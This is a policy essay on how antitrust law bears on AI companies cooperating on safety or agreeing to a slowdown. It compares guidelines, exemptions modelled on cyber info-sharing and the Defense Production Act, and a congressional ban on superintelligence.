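Antitrust guidance would help most with ordinary cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust law deters companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly be beneficial. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents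 asked for protection for AI safety work. The Justice Department can also answer a company's question about a specific plan in a "business review letter". Neither guidelines nor a letter would bind private plaintiffs, so companies that agreed to a real pause would face almost as much legal risk as before.

An antitrust exemption could solve that problem, but its drafters would have to decide what it covered. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested following the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. That approach suits companies warning each other that a training method has produced a deceptive model, but it suits a pause poorly, because companies that share a warning are still free to continue their work and companies that agree to a pause are not.

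The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a closer precedent for joint action. It has allowed companies to make voluntary agreements that the government considers necessary for national defence, and given them a legal defence against antitrust claims. Officials attend the meetings and keep a record. An AI version could go further by forbidding any discussion of prices, letting small developers attend and expiring after a year or two. In September, Amodei suggested that the government need not take part in the conversations, but that would remove the most important safeguard, the presence of officials. Felstead, who wants a narrow mechanism, says AI companies should not receive a general exemption from antitrust law.

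Even a well-supervised exemption would leave the companies some control over how far and how long they slowed down. They would know more than the officials supervising them, and could present the limit that suited them as the only practical one. An American exemption also would not protect them under European law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required.

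### A ban that no company may leave

A ban that Congress imposes on every developer is not legally a cartel, because the Sherman Act covers agreements between private parties and a company under a ban has no choice about complying. The companies' attempts to obtain an antitrust exemption are also weak evidence of whether they would profit from a ban, since an exemption would let them choose a slowdown they liked.

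A lawful restriction can still raise prices as a cartel would, as California's state programme for raisin growers did. That programme restricted a crop people were already buying, whereas a ban on superintelligence would not create a shortage of anything on sale today. The government would also set the limit, and legislators who feared extinction would have no reason to stop at the level most profitable for the companies. A cartel chooses the most profitable limit for its members and can loosen it when that changes.

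A ban could protect the leaders better than a cartel in one respect, because a law would also bind Meta and new American startups, and a treaty might bind Chinese developers. Companies that could not hold a cartel together might therefore want the government to enforce limits for them. It is reasonable to suspect this motive behind a pacing law that keeps the leaders in their current order, or a low cap that exempts their existing models. The suspicion is less plausible for a flat ban on superintelligence, because the leaders would have to give up the products they are spending most of their money to build.

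Whether an agreed slowdown is a cartel depends largely on how much the law lets the companies decide. If Congress authorised developers to agree on a pace, they could run a lawful cartel. If it named an agency to set the pace, the remaining objection would be that the companies might control the agency. Amodei's November outline mostly takes the second approach, since an agency could lengthen the waiting period even if Anthropic objected. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence leaves the companies even less to decide, although they would have plenty to argue over in the charters that would follow its pause.
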